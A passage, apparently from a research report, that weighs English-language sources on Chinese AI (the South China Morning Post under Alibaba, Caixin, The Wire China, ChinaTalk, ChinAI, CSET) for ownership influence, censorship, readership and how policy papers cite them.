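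Two years after Alibaba bought the Post, *A Hong Kong Newspaper on a Mission to Promote China's Soft Power* (Hernández, 2018) reported that the company had revived the paper and given it the mission of improving China's image overseas. The Post had hired dozens of journalists, and its readership was growing fast. Alibaba's money may therefore have made the Post more useful on technology but less critical of Beijing.

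In July 2017 the Post withdrew a column that linked a Hong Kong hotel investor to Xi Jinping's chief of staff. Asia Sentinel's *Good for Alibaba?* described the withdrawal as part of a steady loss of independence. The Post's editors said the column contained "multiple unverifiable insinuations", and the columnist resigned. In 2022 a former senior editor, Peter Langan, said he had left because the paper rejected his three-month investigation into abuses in Xinjiang. The Post replied that the work had not met its standards.

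In academic studies, Felix Wiebrecht (2018) and Mandy Yu and Dezheng Feng (2025) also found that the paper had moved closer to the Chinese government's position and portrayed China in a positive light. Franki Jenkins (2021) compared its coverage of South Africa in 2015 and 2018 with that of China Daily, a state newspaper. She concluded that the Post conveyed Chinese soft power more effectively because of its tone and style.

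Alibaba is not solely responsible for the Post's softer coverage of the mainland. South Carolina Public Radio (2016) reported that the coverage had softened gradually, starting before Ma bought the paper. In 2012, under the previous owner, the editor cut a report on a dissident's suspicious death to two paragraphs, and later admitted that this had been a mistake.

Research on newspaper owners in general is somewhat reassuring. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) examined newspapers that changed owners and found no evidence that they moved towards the average slant of the new owner's other outlets, which it used as a proxy for what the owner wanted. This tells us little about the Post, because Alibaba is a technology company that depends on the Chinese government's goodwill, and the method would not detect a paper softening its coverage of its owner's products.

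None of these studies tested how the Post covers Alibaba's AI. The design of *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) would suit the question better. It compares pairs of news sites, from a sample of up to 2,019, to see whether sites that share more owners cover the same events in a similar tone. A researcher could adapt it by comparing the Post's story on each new Alibaba model with stories in papers that Alibaba does not own.

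So far, only individual cases indicate whether Alibaba's ownership affects the South China Morning Post's coverage. Before Alibaba bought the paper, the Post ran articles questioning the company's business practices, including the sale of counterfeit goods, while Alibaba was trying to list its shares in Hong Kong. Since the purchase, the Post has continued to cover Alibaba's rivals. Its early story on DeepSeek in January 2025 introduced the company favourably, even though DeepSeek had forced Alibaba to cut its prices. The Post's articles about Alibaba also usually mention that Alibaba owns the paper. It would still be sensible to check its stories about Alibaba's models or chip supplies against Caixin or Reuters.

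Alibaba has had stakes in other Chinese media too. Asia Business Daily's *China Urges "Sell Alibaba Media Shares"... Another Pressure on Ma Yun*, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported in March 2021 that the Chinese authorities were pressing Alibaba to sell some of them. At that time Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, held 16.2 percent of 36Kr, which published the Liang interview that ChinaTalk translated in 2024. The stake may have changed by then, and Liang spoke quite freely about undercutting Alibaba. But a translation can reflect the original publisher's interests, and English readers will rarely know who owns shares in that publisher.

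### Caixin and the censors

Caixin is a commercial company. China Media Capital, an investment fund with state backers, bought a large stake in it in 2013, although the holding may have changed since. Like any mainland news site, Caixin needs a government licence, and officials can order it to delete an article. Other Chinese websites may republish news only from outlets on an official list.

In October 2021 China's internet regulator issued a new version of that list and left Caixin out. Caixin could still report and publish on its own site, but the big Chinese portals and news apps were no longer supposed to carry its stories. This cut it off from many readers who would never have visited its site directly. Caixin already charged for its journalism, so the change did less damage than it would have done to an outlet funded entirely by advertising.

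Caixin Global's *Editorial Policy* says that its editors make decisions without influence from advertisers, partners or "any government body". It also says that its reporting complies with the law wherever it operates. For a newsroom in Beijing, that includes censorship law, so readers can't take the claim about government influence literally. Caixin also runs conferences, sometimes with government agencies or corporate sponsors, and says that these don't influence its coverage.

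Caixin's more practical rules are easier to believe. For contentious claims, it looks for documents or at least two independent sources whenever possible. Its journalists may not cover companies in which they or their immediate families have a financial interest. But although Caixin says a human editor reviews all AI-generated text before publication, mistakes still get into its AI-written digests.

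Within these limits, Caixin publishes business news that powerful companies dislike. Its March 2025 cover story included industry sources' account of ByteDance's chip purchases despite the company's denial. Chinese censors generally allow more criticism of companies than of the Communist Party or the army. An investigation into which PLA units were trying to buy Nvidia chips would be far riskier for reporters in Beijing than for Berman and Billman, who work for a magazine the censors have already blocked.

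## Who reads The Wire China, and how often do others cite it?

The Wire China publishes its subscription prices but not its number of subscribers. Its prices and subject matter suggest that most subscribers are professionals, academics and students. Other newsrooms have credited its reporting since its first month. In 2026, the best-known research on Chinese AI from Barboza's company was WireScreen's study of military tenders, but some reports on the study did not mention the magazine.

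### Subscribers

The Wire China costs $249 a year, so few people will subscribe out of casual interest. It offers discounts to students and groups of ten or more, and special rates to universities for campus-wide access. *Wire China*, an entry in the Notre Dame library's catalogue, shows that the university offers the magazine to its readers. A campus subscription can give thousands of people access, but it doesn't show how many of them read the magazine.

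The editors say they want to help citizens and governments make better decisions and businesses become more efficient. They ask how multinationals operate inside China, how cross-border deals work and how foreigners invest there. Investors, company lawyers and trade officials would need the answers more than machine-learning researchers would. The magazine has won or been a finalist for several awards from the Society of Publishers in Asia, which are some evidence of its standing among journalists but don't measure its circulation.

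The magazine's survival is also weak evidence of how many people read it. A thousand individual subscribers paying the full annual price would bring in $249,000 a year, too little to run a New York newsroom with two editors and four staff writers. The magazine would probably need several thousand subscribers to cover its costs from subscriptions alone. But it belongs to a venture-backed company with a second business, so it could keep going with far fewer.

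ChinaTalk makes bolder claims about its audience in a pitch to advertisers. It says thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on it, including people in the White House, at "every relevant US agency" and on the staff of Congress. It also claims readers among Fortune 500 executives, venture capitalists and the largest hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds. It says half its podcast audience is outside the United States but gives no total audience figure.

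The most specific and believable figure in the pitch is more than 200 active subscribers at The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Schneider could count those from their email addresses. He would find it much harder to know whether a White House official relies on his newsletter or even reads it.

Two short biographies of Ding give subscriber totals for ChinAI. The first dates from around 2019, when he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security side of trade with China. He had been writing the newsletter for about a year and had more than 4,000 subscribers. The second, from ChinaFile, was written after he had become a professor at George Washington University and gives more than 14,000, over three times as many. That biography is undated, and the number may well be higher now.

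Fourteen thousand subscribers is a good audience for one academic translating Chinese articles about AI. The figure isn't comparable with a count of paying subscribers, because anyone can sign up for ChinAI for free and forget about it. ChinaFile's biography also says that the subscribers include leading policymakers, scholars and journalists. That is plausible for such a specialised newsletter, but such biographies usually come from their subjects.

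Overall circulation figures would be even less useful for the South China Morning Post and Caixin. Many people read the Post for news about Hong Kong, and a total for Caixin could include readers of the Chinese edition, so neither figure would show how many people follow the outlet's AI coverage in English. The problem is milder for CSET, whose website carries its own research as well as its translations.

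### Policymakers and investors

Some evidence beyond the publishers' own descriptions suggests that policymakers pay attention to the newsletters. The commission invited Ding to testify when ChinAI was about a year old, but he was also leading research on China at an Oxford-based centre for AI governance, so the newsletter was probably not the only reason. Two of the commission's members later discussed an annual report on Schneider's podcast, in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. They evidently thought the audience was worth reaching, but their appearance doesn't show that they read the newsletter.

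Congress also has sources that magazines don't. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Over seven months the committees had demanded documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. They had also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and met privately with federal agencies. An article might prompt an inquiry like this or suggest whom to question, but the committees can then get the facts directly from the companies.

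There is less evidence about investors. ChinaTalk names them in its pitch, and The Wire China covers subjects they care about, such as who owns China's AI start-ups. Berman's list of 52 people in the industry would be an obvious starting point for anyone thinking of investing in it. But because policy researchers cite their sources and fund managers don't cite sources for their trades, a citation search will nearly always make a publication look more important to policy researchers than to investors, whatever its real mix of readers.

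WireScreen's customers can't fill this gap, because a government office can pay for the database without anyone there subscribing to the magazine.

### Early credits to the magazine

The Wire China launched in April 2020, and that month the Financial Times mentioned two of its pieces on chips. One was an interview with Willy Shih of Harvard Business School about how the United States had fallen behind in semiconductors. The other was about how Chinese regulators had complicated Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli chip firm.

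That June the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman praised an essay in the magazine by Orville Schell on the end of American engagement with China. In July The Wire China was the first to report a statement, later censored, from the business group of the vanished tycoon Xiao Jianhua. The Times covered the affair the next day. In January 2021 the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report on foreign corruption that cited the magazine's reporting on Chinese billionaires who hid money in South Dakota trusts.

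This is a respectable record for a magazine less than a year old. Barboza's long career at the Times probably helped, since editors there already knew his work. But most of these early credits were for stories about money and politics, and the two chip pieces were about trade and industry more than AI. One of the few clear examples of an outside institution recommending the magazine's reporting on AI itself is the Hoover Institution's 2025 reading list, which included Cheung's article on cheap, open Chinese models.

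### Who got the credit for the chip stories

WireScreen's study of military tenders reached a much larger audience when The New York Times reported it. Jowi Morales then covered it for Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, in *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. Morales credited WireScreen with the research and the Times with most of the details. One detail was that a military cybersecurity unit wanted servers with A100 chips to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Morales did not mention The Wire China, although Billman had written about the same study there.

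This was fair enough, because WireScreen had done the research and the Times had brought it to wider notice. But where Billman had cautiously written "sought", Morales opened by saying that the PLA had been "actively purchasing" the chips, and then described cases in which units had tried to get them. Readers of Tom's Hardware therefore got a stronger claim than readers of Barboza's magazine.

The July cover story on Nvidia's partners was the magazine's own work, so it is a better test of whether people credit The Wire China by name. CSET's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) does name the magazine, but it is a notice that Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher, had commented in the article. CSET publishes similar notices when he appears in the Financial Times, The Wall Street Journal, CNBC or Politico. Bresnick was a sensible person to ask because he co-wrote CSET's report on what the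 PLA wants from AI, and the notice shows that a specialist was willing to talk to the magazine. But CSET was publicising its researcher, not relying on Berman's findings, so the notice isn't a citation in the usual sense.

In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published a chip study that also used Chinese government records. It found that universities and research institutes in China had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In its summary, C4ADS credited Bloomberg and The New York Times for reporting on Megaspeed, a large importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, but did not name The Wire China or WireScreen. Investigators who search Chinese records themselves have little reason to credit another organisation that searched similar ones.

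Findings from these records can also lose their source as people repeat them. On 18 November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which has a chapter on China's AI industry "from wafer to weights". The next day the Taiwanese news site Newtalk summarised the report's findings on military chips in a Chinese-language article, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026). The article mentions procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which units linked to the PLA repeatedly sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips.

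Costello's study for WireScreen covered those same years, so it is a natural guess for the source, but the Newtalk article doesn't say who collected the records. It also doesn't credit Reuters for the detail that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought H200s, although it credits Reuters for another finding in the next paragraph. Counting the sources it names would therefore miss any part WireScreen played.

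### Citations in policy papers

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* contains one of the clearest credits to any of the six sources among Washington papers on Chinese AI. Its author, Gregory Allen, called a piece by Nicholas Welch, Lily Ottinger and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk a "high-quality recent analysis". They argued that China's shortage of computing power came less from having too few chips than from using them poorly, with many small and medium-sized data centres sitting idle. Allen used this argument in one of his 21 main judgements to explain how China might get more out of the chips it already had.

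A credit like this counts for more than a passing mention because the analysis contributed to the argument. But CSIS has funded ChinaTalk in the past, and that connection is a reason to discount the credit a little.

The commission's own staff cite a wide range of sources. In its first nine pages, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on China's open models, cites the South China Morning Post once and CSET once, both in footnotes. The Post is cited for a Bank of America estimate that Chinese capital spending on AI could reach $98 billion in 2025. That is more than twice the figure in the main text, which covers only the major cloud providers, so the footnote shows readers that estimates differ. The CSET citation, in a note on the Chinese term for "general AI", is to a 2022 research report. A simple tally would include this citation in CSET's total, but it is not evidence that anyone used CSET's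 translations.

The House Select Committee on China (2025) produced one of the best-known official reports on DeepSeek. According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee used the analytics firm SemiAnalysis as the source for its estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors.

SemiAnalysis is Dylan Patel's firm, and ChinaTalk and CSET had both repeated his estimates. Someone on the committee's staff may first have seen the number in one of those newsletters but would still credit SemiAnalysis, which made the estimate. Good researchers usually trace a claim to its source, so they seldom cite the newsletter that led them to it.

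The same habit reduces citations from people who read Chinese. Matt Sheehan, whom The Wire China interviewed about China's AI rules in 2023, later co-wrote a history of those rules, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). The paper comes from a Carnegie project that works from Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Its researchers can go straight to a regulation or a Chinese scholar's article. English-language reporting may still alert them to something new, but they don't need to cite it.

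### Could anyone rank the six by citations?

These examples are too few and too varied to rank the sources. ChinaTalk, CSET and the Post have each been useful to at least one policy researcher writing about Chinese AI, but The Wire China and Caixin may have been at least as useful, and ChinAI may have influenced people who write about the subject.

A fair count of citations would start with a fixed list of policy documents, chosen before anyone looked at their notes. The list would include the AI chapter of the commission's annual report, the House report on DeepSeek, and the CSIS and Carnegie papers. The counter would then read every note and also record when a document never cites a source. Citations of WireScreen would be counted separately from those of The Wire China, and citations of CSET's research separately from those of its translations. Automated search results would need checking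 by hand, because "The Wire" is also the name of an Indian news site.

Even a careful count of citations would favour the Post because it is a daily newspaper and publishes far more than The Wire China, which publishes at most about 270 pieces a year on all subjects. The Post will collect more citations even if each of its stories is less useful. Dividing each source's citations by the number of AI stories it published would correct for much of this.

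The Wire China's paywall also reduces how often others cite it. A researcher who cites a CSET document or an issue of ChinAI knows that every reader can open it. When a Wire China story is about a tender, citing the tender itself is often more convenient, and Berman and Billman make that easier by linking to their evidence.
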